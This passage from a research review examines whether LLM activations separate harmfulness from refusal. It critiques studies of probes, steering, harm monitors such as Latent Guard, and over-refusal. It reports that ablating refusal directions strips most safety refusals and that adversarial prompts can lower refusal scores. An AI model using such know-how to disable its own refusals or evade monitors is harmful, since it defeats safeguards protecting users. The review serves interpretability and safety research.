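At both layers, Qwen's harmfulness direction in the reply is closer to the refusal direction in the reply than to the other harmfulness direction, so it fails Campbell and Fiske's same-method comparison. One reason may be that the two harmfulness directions measure different things, since one concerns the user's request and the other the text of the reply.

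A change of position may be enough to produce cosines as low as those between harmfulness and refusal before the reply. Chua and colleagues report values of 0.05 to 0.17 across most of Qwen's layers and treat this as separation. But at layer 12, directions for the *same* concept at different positions have cosines of only 0.10 and 0.19.

The formulas for the reply reveal another problem. Write B, H and R for the average activations on benign replies, harmful replies and refusals. The harmfulness direction points along H − B and the refusal direction along R − H. If their cosine is positive, then

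(H − B) · (R − H) > 0, so (H − B) · R > (H − B) · H

The two sides of the second inequality are the average harmfulness scores of refusals (left) and harmful replies (right), multiplied by the same constant. The cosine is positive at both layers in both models, so refusals score higher on this "harmfulness" direction than harmful replies do. The direction therefore cannot be a good measure of how harmful a reply is. It might instead detect that the conversation is about something dangerous, which refusals often mention.

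Chua and colleagues also chose layers using a score that rewards separation:

score = (1 − |c₁|)(1 − |c₂|)|c₃||c₄|

Here c₁ and c₂ are the cosines between harmfulness and refusal before and during the reply, while c₃ and c₄ are the cosines between directions for the same concept. The score is highest where directions for different concepts are far apart and directions for the same concept stay aligned. This is a sensible way to find a layer to work on, but the chosen layer is a poor guide to the rest of the model. The paper compares five model families at each model's chosen layer, so it shows that all five have a relatively favourable layer, but not that separation is typical across layers. Even at the chosen layers, the separation before the reply varied between families.

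### Training the two directions to move together

Chua and colleagues looked for separate directions in order to join them. If an adversarial prompt can lower the refusal score while the harmfulness score stays high, a model in which the two rise together should be harder to fool. Their method, HARC (short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling), fine-tunes the model with a penalty on each harmful prompt:

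penalty = max(0, 0.5 − p_H) + max(0, 0.5 − p_R)

In this formula, p_H is the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_R is the cosine between the activation just before the reply and the refusal direction. The penalty disappears only when both reach 0.5. On harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive value of either. A similar penalty applies to the reply, and other terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

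After training, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions rose markedly at the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen). A judge rated the harmfulness of replies to adversarial prompts from 0 to 1, and the average rating fell from 0.430 to 0.092 for Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 for Qwen. Both models also refused fewer of the safe XSTest prompts. The coupling seems to have contributed to the drop in harmfulness. On a smaller set of attacks, Llama scored 0.233 when trained without the coupling term and 0.120 with the full method.

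The separation between harmfulness and refusal can therefore change with training, and a developer can reduce it on purpose. A result for one model may not hold for a fine-tuned version of it, so a developer would need to repeat the tests after each round of safety training. Coupling harmfulness and refusal also makes it less useful to run both probes. A second probe adds information only when the two scores disagree, and this training aims to make such disagreements rarer.

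### Measuring both concepts at both positions

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports a fuller comparison on 15 models from four developers. Its main test set included many of the unusual cases, which are harmful prompts that a model did not refuse and harmless prompts that it did. Each model refused between 198 and 340 of the 410 harmful prompts and between 23 and 123 of the 638 harmless ones.

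Mishra and colleagues used disagreements between models to find out whether a score follows the model's own refusals. For models A and B, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's score for A's refusals on these prompts, and π_BA the same for B. Their statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose both scores depend only on the text and rank the prompts identically. If A's score ranks the prompts that A refused above those that B refused 70% of the time, B's score ranks the prompts that B refused above those that A refused only 30% of the time, so Π = 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. If each score instead predicted its own model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, Π would be 0.4. Scoring prompts by the probability that a model's reply opens with a typical refusal word gave a Π of 0.45 on this test set.

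They applied this test to Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues built by averaging the score s over all layers at the end of the request. It had a Π of 0.04 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06), while the same kind of score taken just before the reply had a Π of 0.23 (0.19 to 0.25). This supports Zhao and colleagues' finding about the two positions in many more models. The end-of-request score may still partly reflect refusal, since a tendency to refuse that all the models shared would also give a Π of 0. In 6 of the 15 models, that score also distinguished harmless prompts that the model refused from equally refusable ones that it answered.

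Mishra and colleagues then tested each concept at each position, using 2,248 prompts reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless or the reverse. They computed some of their refusal directions by comparing refused with answered requests within the harmful group, so harmfulness could not explain the difference.

| Measure | Π at the end of the request | Π just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard's score | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.42 |
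| Refusal directions | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.44 to 0.48 |
| Probes trained on at least 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.12 to 0.18 |

At the end of the request, even the measures built to detect refusal didn't closely track the model's refusals, and neither did any other measure, so a "refusal" direction from this position is a poor measure of refusal. Just before the reply, Latent Guard's score behaved like a refusal direction, although its name and purpose concern harm. In both cases, the position was a better guide than the name to what the score tracked.

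The last column also contains the better evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separable. The probes trained on many harmfulness labels followed refusals far less than the refusal directions did, and token position cannot explain this difference because all three measures there use the same token. The estimator seems to matter as well as the labels, because recomputing Latent Guard's averages from 2,000 examples per class did not change its advantage over the model's refusals, while the trained probes lost theirs.

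The results also depend on the layer. In roughly the first 40% of layers, the score just before the reply was as weakly related to refusal as the score at the end of the request. The link between the pre-reply score and refusal appeared in the middle layers and became strongest near the end of the model. It is therefore too simple to say that harmfulness is represented at one token and refusal at another.

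### Is the other signal harmfulness?

A score that does not vary with refusal may measure something other than harmfulness, such as wording. Latent Guard is a useful test because it is meant to catch harmful requests that the model would answer.

Zhao and colleagues found that Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, and sometimes much better. On one type of adversarial prompt given to Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. But when every prompt in a test is harmful, a monitor can raise its accuracy by flagging more prompts, whether or not they are harmful.

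Mishra and colleagues removed this advantage by including harmless prompts and comparing rankings. On their reworded prompts, the published version of Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62, and Llama Guard 3 beat it in all 15 models. Training Latent Guard on 2,000 examples per class raised its AUROC only to 0.65, while a classifier using only counts of words and word pairs reached 0.75 with the same data.

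They also set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged harmless prompts at the same rate as the model refused them. The models refused a median of 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 23% when it read the end of the request and 44% when it read the last token before the reply. So the end-of-request version, which depends less on refusal, was worse at finding harm than the refusals it was meant to improve on.

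The 44% is also less impressive than it looks. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of a list of phrases. In their audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. Part of the monitor's lead therefore comes from detecting refusals that the phrase list missed.

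Other probes at the end of the request did better than Latent Guard. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class reached an AUROC of 0.809, but a classifier using text embeddings from a separate model came close, at 0.794. On one type of rewording, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the classifier's, and the probe was clearly better in all 15 models. This is some evidence that the activations contain information about harm that the text classifier did not extract.

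When the threshold was set only on harmless requests that contained one or two alarming words, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. The text-embedding classifier caught only about 3 points more. But at that threshold, the linear probe on activations at the end of the request flagged 59% of another group of harmless prompts, while the models refused only 4% of them.

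## Are different kinds of refusal one concept?

So far, "refusal" has mostly meant declining a harmful request, or a harmless one that sounds harmful. Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. A model might decline to say who wrote a novel that doesn't exist because it lacks the knowledge, to transcribe a recording because it can only process text, or to "fix it" because the user never said what "it" is. When a model declines because it lacks knowledge or the question is unanswerable, researchers often call this *abstention* to distinguish it from safety refusal.

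If all kinds of refusal share one representation, a refusal probe's score will rise for vague questions as well as for requests for bomb-making instructions, so a developer using it to find misuse will get false alarms. If the kinds have separate representations, a probe trained on safety refusals will miss the other kinds.

### Eleven sets of prompts

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six contain requests that a model should decline on safety or policy grounds, such as requests for hate speech or professional advice. Two contain requests beyond the model's abilities, including ones that treat it as human ("Why did you hit me?"), and two contain incomplete or ambiguous requests. The last is meant to cover over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless requests. For each set, the researchers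 computed the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts it should decline and on 32 benign prompts, measured just before the reply.

In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety, policy and over-refusal, and one for inability and incomplete requests. For example, the directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and one of the general safety sets had a cosine of 0.13.

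The over-refusal set may not measure over-refusal. According to an appendix, its "should decline" side comes from the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which would explain why the set falls in the safety cluster. Joad and colleagues separately tested actual over-refusals by subtracting benign prompts that the model answered from benign prompts that it refused. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction for refused harmful prompts.

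However, mistaken-refusal directions from different prompt sets were not very similar to each other either. A direction from 23 mistaken refusals on XSTest had a cosine of 0.15 with the mistaken-refusal direction from a much larger pool of prompts, but 0.53 with that pool's direction for refused *harmful* prompts. Using only 23 prompts adds noise, but that should lower both cosines, so it does not explain the gap. A more likely reason is that XSTest's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. "Mistaken refusal" therefore lacks convergent validity here, and its low cosine with safety refusal is weak evidence that it is a separate concept.

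### Sampling noise and dataset effects

With only 32 prompts per class, some of the distance between directions could be sampling noise. When Joad and colleagues rebuilt the directions from other draws of 32 prompts, directions for the same category had average cosines of 0.956 to 0.990. These figures somewhat overstate reliability because the pools for hate speech and professional advice held fewer than 50 prompts after filtering, so any two draws of 32 from them shared at least 15. Directions for refused harmful prompts, built from separate samples of a much larger pool, had a cosine of 0.92. Correcting an observed cosine of 0.5 for a reliability of 0.92 raises it only to 0.54, so noise explains little of the distance.

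The choice of benign prompts is a bigger problem. Ten of the 11 sets share a benign pool from the benchmark WildGuardMix, and a shared baseline can make directions more similar. Nine of these ten also draw the prompts they contrast with that pool from a different benchmark, either SorryBench or CoCoNot, so their directions include any difference in style between that benchmark and WildGuardMix.

The published cosines suggest that this matters. All four sets for inability and incomplete requests come from CoCoNot. The table gives the average cosine between their directions and the safety directions from each benchmark, counting the XSTest set as safety.

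| Source of the safety prompts | Source of the benign prompts | Average cosine with the four CoCoNot sets |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |

Safety refusal looks quite separate from the other kinds of refusal when both sides of the safety contrast come from one benchmark, but much less separate when they come from different benchmarks. CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to the direction for CoCoNot's indeterminate requests (cosine 0.72) than to WildGuardMix's safety direction (0.66). If the benchmark counts as the method, this fails Campbell and Fiske's same-method comparison. The kind of refusal still matters, because CoCoNot's safety direction has cosines of 0.81 to 0.89 with the four safety directions from SorryBench. But the typical cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 reflects both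 the kind of refusal and the benchmark.

Topic is a less likely explanation. Every set covered many topics, and Joad and colleagues also rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities while keeping the topic the same. When they steered Gemma along a direction rebuilt from these prompts, 26 of its 50 replies to harmful requests cited its own limitations, up from 6. Three of the other five kinds of rewriting also changed the reasons in the replies as intended, though by less, and the other two did not.

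### One control with different wording

Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The unsteered model had refused half of each group. At the main steering strength, steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. They concluded that the directions all act like a single control that makes a model refuse more harmful requests but also more benign ones.

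At that strength the model refuses almost everything, so any differences between the directions would barely show. At 30% of that strength, Gemma refused over 90% of the harmful prompts with every direction. But it refused 56% to 82% of the benign prompts with the directions in the safety cluster, and only 38% to 40% with the others. Doubling this lower strength raised the benign refusal rate to 66% for the direction for requests that treat the model as human, the same rate as the direction for help with crimes had before the doubling. The directions may therefore differ mainly in how strongly they push the model towards refusal.

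The directions also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. When steered along either inability direction, Gemma cited its own limitations in every classified refusal. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it treat 76% of the harmful requests as unclear, although their meaning was obvious. The pattern was weaker in the other models. For example, Llama most often gave safety reasons when steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human.

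Ablation separated the kinds of refusal better than steering did. Gemma had originally refused every prompt in the safety cluster. With a safety direction removed, it refused at most 15% of the prompts in each of that cluster's sets, but 34% to 45% in the other four sets. Joad and colleagues summarise the remaining refusal across models as roughly 30% to 50%, though it was as low as 11% for incomplete requests in Llama. Llama also refused 43% of CoCoNot's *safety* prompts after ablation, so some of the remaining refusal may be specific to CoCoNot rather than to a kind of refusal.

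The researchers report that ablating one direction built from all 11 sets removed 70% to 87% of refusals, which they take as evidence of a shared component. The detailed results support this less strongly, since directions built by simply taking three harmful prompts from each set removed 35% to 46% on average, and a direction built from WildGuardMix alone matched the 87%.

Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to explain how different directions could have such similar effects. This second network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For example, two refusal directions might be (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) when written in terms of three perpendicular features. Their cosine is 0.5, but both push equally along the first feature. If that feature triggers refusal and the other two affect the wording, steering along either direction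 will make the model refuse, but with different stated reasons.

For each set, the researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered benign ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 sets, while others were more specific, such as one for requests to transcribe audio. The 893 may overstate how much the sets share, because only a few features are active at any token. Fewer than 1,000 may distinguish the prompts in a given set, and ties could fill the rest of each list with the same irrelevant features. But the specific features fit the differences in wording, and steering along the average of each set's top ten features also increased refusal, much more than steering with random features did.

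### Giving each refusal its own control

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the shared baseline in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by writing 213 groups of prompts in which all four prompts share a topic and form. In one group, the user asks how to find a phone number, and only the number's owner changes between prompts.

| Prompt | Whose phone number the user wants |
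|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | a character in a novel that does not exist |
| Its control | the Library of Congress |
| Safety refusal | a named person in the user's apartment building |
| Its control | the building's management office |

Son and colleagues kept a group of prompts only if all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. Three were standard Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and the other three were versions further trained to refuse for both knowledge and safety reasons. The researchers subtracted the activations for each control from those for its refusal prompt, then averaged the differences to get one direction for knowledge refusal and one for safety refusal.

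The two directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79, measured in each model at the layer where they were most similar. In two newer models, the cosines were 0.72 and 0.78. These results are better evidence of a real overlap than Joad and colleagues' cosines because neither a shared benign pool nor a difference between benchmarks could have produced them.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common and a specific part. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39, which they present as evidence that the shared component dominates. But these numbers follow directly from the cosine. The common axis lies halfway between the two directions, so if their cosine is c, the lengths must be

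common = √((1 + c)/2)  and  specific = √((1 − c)/2)

For c = 0.70, this gives a common part of length 0.92 and a remainder of length 0.39. The common part is longer whenever c is positive, and even perpendicular directions would have a "common" part of length 0.71. Both lengths depend only on the cosine, so the split provides no additional evidence.

The high cosine could also come partly from a difference between official and unofficial targets, which has nothing to do with refusal. Son and colleagues had a language model write the controls and instructed it to favour public institutions and official contact points for both kinds of control. The Library of Congress and the management office both fit this pattern.

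They did find signs that the shared direction partly concerns refusal. In one of the trained models, the common direction at the final layer made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers propose that earlier layers determine that the model will refuse, and the last layers determine the specific reason. This fits Joad and colleagues' steering results, where different directions had similar effects on whether the model refused but changed the reason it gave.

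### Why transfer can be asymmetric

Son and colleagues next trained probes to separate one kind of refusal from its controls and tested them on the other kind. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The same gap appeared in two newer models and on a second set of prompts based on XSTest.

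It may seem odd that similarity can run more strongly in one direction, since a correlation or a cosine between A and B is the same as between B and A. But transfer accuracy also depends on how far apart the classes are in the data used for testing. Suppose that activations have two entries, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Refusals differ from their controls by

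knowledge: (2, 4)  and  safety: (2, 0)

The two differences have a cosine of 0.45. A probe trained on safety uses only the first entry, where the knowledge classes are 2 apart. If its threshold is halfway between them, its accuracy on knowledge is 84%, the same as on safety. A probe trained on knowledge weights the second entry twice as much as the first. Along that direction, the knowledge classes are 4.5 apart but the safety classes are only 0.9 apart, so its accuracy is 99% on knowledge and 67% on safety.

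In general, the gap a transferred probe measures is the length of the tested concept's difference vector multiplied by its cosine with the probe direction. The cosine is the same whichever concept the probe is trained on, so the asymmetry in this example comes entirely from the knowledge classes being further apart.

Asymmetric transfer alone cannot establish which concept has the extra component. Son and colleagues instead take their result to suggest that safety refusal relies more on the shared component, while knowledge refusal has more of its own. The example seems to fit their interpretation because only knowledge uses the second entry. But rotating the axes could make knowledge use only one entry and safety use both, without changing any of the accuracies.

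Their figures suggest that knowledge refusals are easier to separate from their controls than safety refusals are. Probes tested on the kind of refusal they were trained on were 95% to 96% accurate for knowledge and 82% to 86% accurate for safety. In the original Llama model, safety probes were 85% accurate on knowledge refusals. Under the assumptions of the example, that figure and the two within-kind accuracies imply that knowledge probes should be about 72% accurate on safety refusals, but they were 59% accurate. The difference in how easily the two kinds separate from their controls may therefore explain more than half of the asymmetry in transfer in that model.

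The threshold could account for some of the rest, because Son and colleagues didn't adjust it when they applied each probe to the other kind of refusal. If safety prompts and their controls both scored low on a knowledge probe, the probe would label nearly all of them as controls and have an accuracy near 50%, even if it scored most safety prompts above their controls. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would show whether this happened.

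### Studies that found little overlap

*Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan) compared safety refusal with abstention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The difference-of-means directions for the two behaviors had an average cosine similarity of 0.049 across layers, with a maximum of 0.183. In the strongest ablation setting, removing the safety direction cut safety refusal from 98% to 16%, while abstention went from 82% to 88%, a change that was not statistically significant. Safety refusal can be largely removed from this model without removing abstention.

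The reverse is less clear, because ablating the abstention direction had only a weak effect, even though a probe on the same kind of activations classified held-out examples with 100% accuracy. Aaliyan found a direction that controls safety refusal, but not one that clearly controls abstention. The low cosine similarity shows that the two directions differ, but the two behaviors could still share a mechanism that the abstention direction missed.

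In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions with no valid answer, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. Models often answer them anyway. Du and Hu asked whether the models fail to recognise that the questions are impossible, or recognise it without acting on it.

For 11 models, the researchers removed the 100 directions along which activations varied most among *answerable* prompts. These directions should mostly reflect topic and format. They then computed the difference between the mean remaining activations for impossible and answerable prompts. This "recognition" direction separated new impossible prompts from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939, so information about impossibility was present before the models replied. It was almost perpendicular to the safety-refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.087.

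With the 100 directions left in, the cosine averaged 0.240 and reached 0.781 in one case. Du and Hu attribute about 81% of the cosine's size to those directions. This supports their view that most of the similarity comes from topic and format, although the directions could also contain some information about whether to answer.

Recognising that a question is impossible also differs from declining to answer it, just as recognising harm differs from refusing. Du and Hu therefore built another direction from impossible questions alone, comparing replies that acknowledged the problem with replies that gave an answer. On the six main combinations of model and question type, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the recognition direction but only 0.08 with the safety refusal direction.

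Even this does not quite compare two kinds of refusal, because a model can acknowledge the problem by writing that the value is undefined, which is a correct answer. Du and Hu could not build a direction for explicit refusals because these were almost absent, with none among the 50 impossible prompts in each combination. Steering along the recognition direction made models acknowledge impossibility more often but hardly increased explicit refusals.

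### Why the cosines disagree

All four studies found differences between the kinds of refusal. None of their cosines between safety refusal and another kind comes close to the 0.92 that Joad and colleagues got by rebuilding a single direction from separate samples. Both studies that ablated a safety direction also found that this reduced other kinds of refusal less than safety refusal. The studies differ on how much the kinds overlap, and differences between models cannot be the main reason. For Gemma-2-9B, the cosine was 0.12 in Aaliyan's study and 0.71 in Son and colleagues', while Joad and colleagues' values ranged from −0.06 to 0.72.

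Matched controls do not always produce a high cosine. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) also used separate controls for each kind of refusal. For missing knowledge, for instance, it compared real novels with invented ones, and for ambiguity, it compared "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" with the same title without the year, which could mean more than one film. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety.

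These values come from a different layer for each kind (17, 19 and 20), which may have lowered them. The topics also differed between kinds, whereas Son and colleagues used the same topic and form for both refusals in a group. Matching the topics removes a difference that could hide a shared refusal signal. But it can also add similarity if both controls change the request in the same way, as may have happened with the preference for public institutions. The true overlap could therefore lie between the two results.

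The non-safety kinds may not form one concept either. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, built directions for questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. In three models, these directions had cosines of 0.24 to 0.57 with each other. Their main shared component had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.68 with safety refusal, depending on the model. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the shared component averages over several kinds of abstention and so is less noisy than a direction for one kind. Still, they give little reason to treat abstention as a single concept clearly separate from safety refusal. Steering along the shared component produced different explanations from steering along the safety direction, but abstention and safety refusal were not independent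 under steering.

The choice of estimator also affects what is measured. In a small Qwen3 model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a difference of means for declining to answer picked up the topic and how recent the events in the question were, while a trained probe picked up the stock phrase the model was about to use to begin its refusal.

Most of these directions also come from comparing different types of request, so they mix the refusal with the reason for it. In Son and colleagues' data, the models declined every question about an invented target and answered every control question. A knowledge-refusal direction from such data could represent the invented target, the decision to decline, or both. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem for some of their safety-refusal directions by comparing harmful requests that were refused with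 harmful requests that were answered. A cleaner test would compare refused and answered requests of the same type for each kind of refusal. Du and Hu made a similar comparison for impossible questions, but their safety direction came from comparing harmful with harmless prompts.

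## Do toxicity and types of harm share one direction?

A single harmfulness probe can cover harms as different as racial abuse, malware and investment fraud only if the model represents them similarly. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found in *Death by a Thousand Directions* that the directions for 55 types of harm were nearly parallel. This seems to support using one probe, but their choice of harmless prompts could also explain the result.

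### Fifty-five probes and one component

Shah and colleagues took their harmful prompts from CatQA, a dataset with 11 categories of harm, each divided into five types. For each type, they trained a linear probe on 10 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They trained a separate set of probes on the attention output of each layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

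The researchers used singular value decomposition to find out how many dimensions the 55 directions take up. This method finds the axis along which the vectors have the largest total squared component, then the axis perpendicular to it with the next largest total, and so on. An axis's share of the "energy" is its total, which is the square of its singular value, divided by the sum of all the totals. For example, if two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6, the first axis lies halfway between them and holds 80% of the energy. The effective rank is the smallest number of axes that together hold a chosen share of the energy. With the share set at 95%, the effective rank was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last.

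This result is easier to judge as a cosine. Take n directions of length 1, with a cosine of c between every pair. The first axis points along their sum, which has a squared length of n(1 + (n − 1)c), and each direction's dot product with the sum is 1 + (n − 1)c. The squared component of each direction along the axis is therefore

(1 + (n − 1)c)² / (n(1 + (n − 1)c)) = c + (1 − c)/n

This is also the axis's share of the energy. For n = 55, a share of 0.95 gives c = 0.949. If the probes' weight vectors have similar lengths, the finding means that their average cosine is about 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. Joad and colleagues got almost the same average, 0.96, when they compared a single harmful-versus-benign direction with re-estimates of the same direction from very small samples. By that standard, the probes for racial hate and employment scams would be almost indistinguishable.

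### Harmfulness or a shared safe class?

The paper's phrase "a set of safe prompts" suggests that all 55 probes shared the same ten, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly. Either way, all the safe prompts came from Alpaca, so every probe could use any feature that distinguishes CatQA's questions from Alpaca's instructions, even one unrelated to harm.

Sampling error in a shared baseline could not produce cosines this high by itself. Without any signal, it produces cosines of only about 0.5, which would give 55 directions an effective rank of about 50. However, a consistent difference between the two datasets could produce cosines this high. If the part of each direction specific to its type has length 1, a cosine of 0.95 requires the part common to all types to have a squared length of 19, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. We cannot tell from the cosine how much of the 19 comes from harmfulness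 and how much from the datasets.

The missing control is to compute each direction against its own harmless prompts, matched to the harmful ones in topic and form. Removing the difference between the datasets in this way would leave a cosine of 18/19, or 0.95 again, if harmfulness accounts for 18 of the 19, but only 1/2 if it accounts for 1.

A researcher could also compare the types of harm with each other after subtracting the average of all 55 directions from each one. Unrelated types should then have cosines of about −1/54, while racial hate and religious intolerance should have a clearly positive one. Shah and colleagues ran a rough version of this test when they grouped the probes' weights into clusters and compared the clusters with CatQA's 11 categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never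 exceeded 0.072. This does not show that the model lacks such structure, because with only ten harmful prompts per type, the part of each direction specific to its type may be mostly noise. But the result gives little support for treating the 55 directions as measures of different types of harm, beyond the direction they share.

The probes' highest-scoring words also suggest that the common direction is not simply harmfulness. On 300 snippets of web text, a weapons probe and a data-theft probe shared nine of their ten top words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". CatQA's types also include tax planning and retirement planning. Harm seems unlikely to explain why a direction for tax planning would nearly coincide with one for racial hate, unless the tax questions are about evasion.

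### Lower accuracy on outside data

The probes had an average accuracy of 0.90 on held-out data from the same sources. This must be accuracy on individual tokens, because holding out a tenth of 20 prompts would leave only two for testing, and each probe could then score only 0, 0.5 or 1. If tokens from the same prompt were in both the training and held-out data, a probe could have scored well by recognizing that prompt's topic.

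Shah and colleagues then tested the probes on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems from the dataset GSM8K, flagging a prompt if any of the 55 probes did. Average accuracy across layers fell to 0.65. Most errors were harmful prompts that no probe flagged, especially in the early and late layers. If the probes had cleared every maths problem, 0.65 would mean that they caught only 30% of the harmful prompts on average. This is a poor result for 55 probes, but if the probes are nearly parallel, they would mostly flag the same prompts, so combining them would add little.

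Other harmfulness probes also do worse on outside data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), probes had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on their own sources, even when the harmful and harmless requests had identical word counts. Their AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.93 against another source's harmless requests, which were written to look harmful.

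### New probes after ablation

Shah and colleagues next removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were almost as accurate, with an average accuracy of 0.87. They were also linear, so their accuracy shows that linear information remained after the removal, although the researchers suggest that each type of harm may have a nonlinear representation.

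For example, suppose harmful prompts average (3, 3) and harmless ones (0, 0), and the second entry is so noisy that a probe uses only the first. Removing the probe's direction deletes the first entry, but the averages still differ by 3 on the second, and a new probe can use that. Removing the difference of means, (3, 3), would make the averages equal, leaving no difference between them for a linear probe to use. The success of the new probes therefore shows that the original weights did not capture everything that separates the classes, but it does not show whether the remaining difference concerns harm or the style of the two datasets.

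The new probes were also similar to one another. One component held at least 84% of their energy at every layer, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.84. So there were at least two separate ways to distinguish CatQA from Alpaca, each largely shared by all 55 types. An effective rank of 1 describes only the weights from one round of training, and the activations can contain much more than those weights capture.

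The ablation results are also inconclusive. Removing all 55 directions during generation raised the share of safe replies to harmful prompts from 89% to 91%, and so did removing only the dominant one. Shah and colleagues see this similarity as support for a single dimension, but each change amounts to two prompts out of 100. Steering along the dominant direction had a much larger effect in Llama, where it cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B, the attack succeeded every time with or without steering.

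### Matched harmless prompts

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) came close to running the missing control. They used CatQA's 11 categories but gave each its own 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the harmless prompt asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They computed a direction for each category from its own pairs, and a general harm direction from pairs spread across all the categories. They did not report the cosines between the category directions, which would have shown directly whether the directions stay nearly parallel when the prompts are matched.

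They removed the general direction from each category's direction and steered three models with the remainder. They used Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task, in which the model says whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. The remainders for hate and adult content made the models answer "Certainly" much more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five had little or no effect. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

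The effects on harmfulness judgements and on refusals also ranked the categories differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate raised harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless instructions. The remainder for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless instructions. A single harmfulness dimension that leads to refusal could not easily produce this reversal.

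It is less clear that the remainders represent kinds of *harm*. The example pair for adult content contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic one, so the remainder could be adding sexual content to the instruction, which the model then classifies as harmful. Errors in estimating the general direction would also leave some general harm in every remainder. Park and colleagues rescaled every remainder to the same fraction of the general direction's length before steering (25% in two models and 60% in the third), so these errors would matter most where the remainder was originally small. They also found that most remainders increased the activation's similarity to general harm in later layers, even though they were perpendicular to it where they were added. The remainders' effects are therefore not independent of general harm.

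The model's weights provide stronger evidence that types of harm have something in common. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, estimated how much each weight helped a model to produce harmful replies. They then set the most important weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful replies to prompts designed to get around refusal. Removing weights identified from malware replies alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded prompts that belonged to both the training and the test category. Removing random weights did not have this effect.

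This result concerns harmful replies, whereas Shah and colleagues trained their probes on requests. After the removal, the models could still detect harmful requests and explain their risks. Types of harm could therefore share a mechanism for producing harmful replies without sharing one direction for recognising harmful requests.

### Structure outside the largest component

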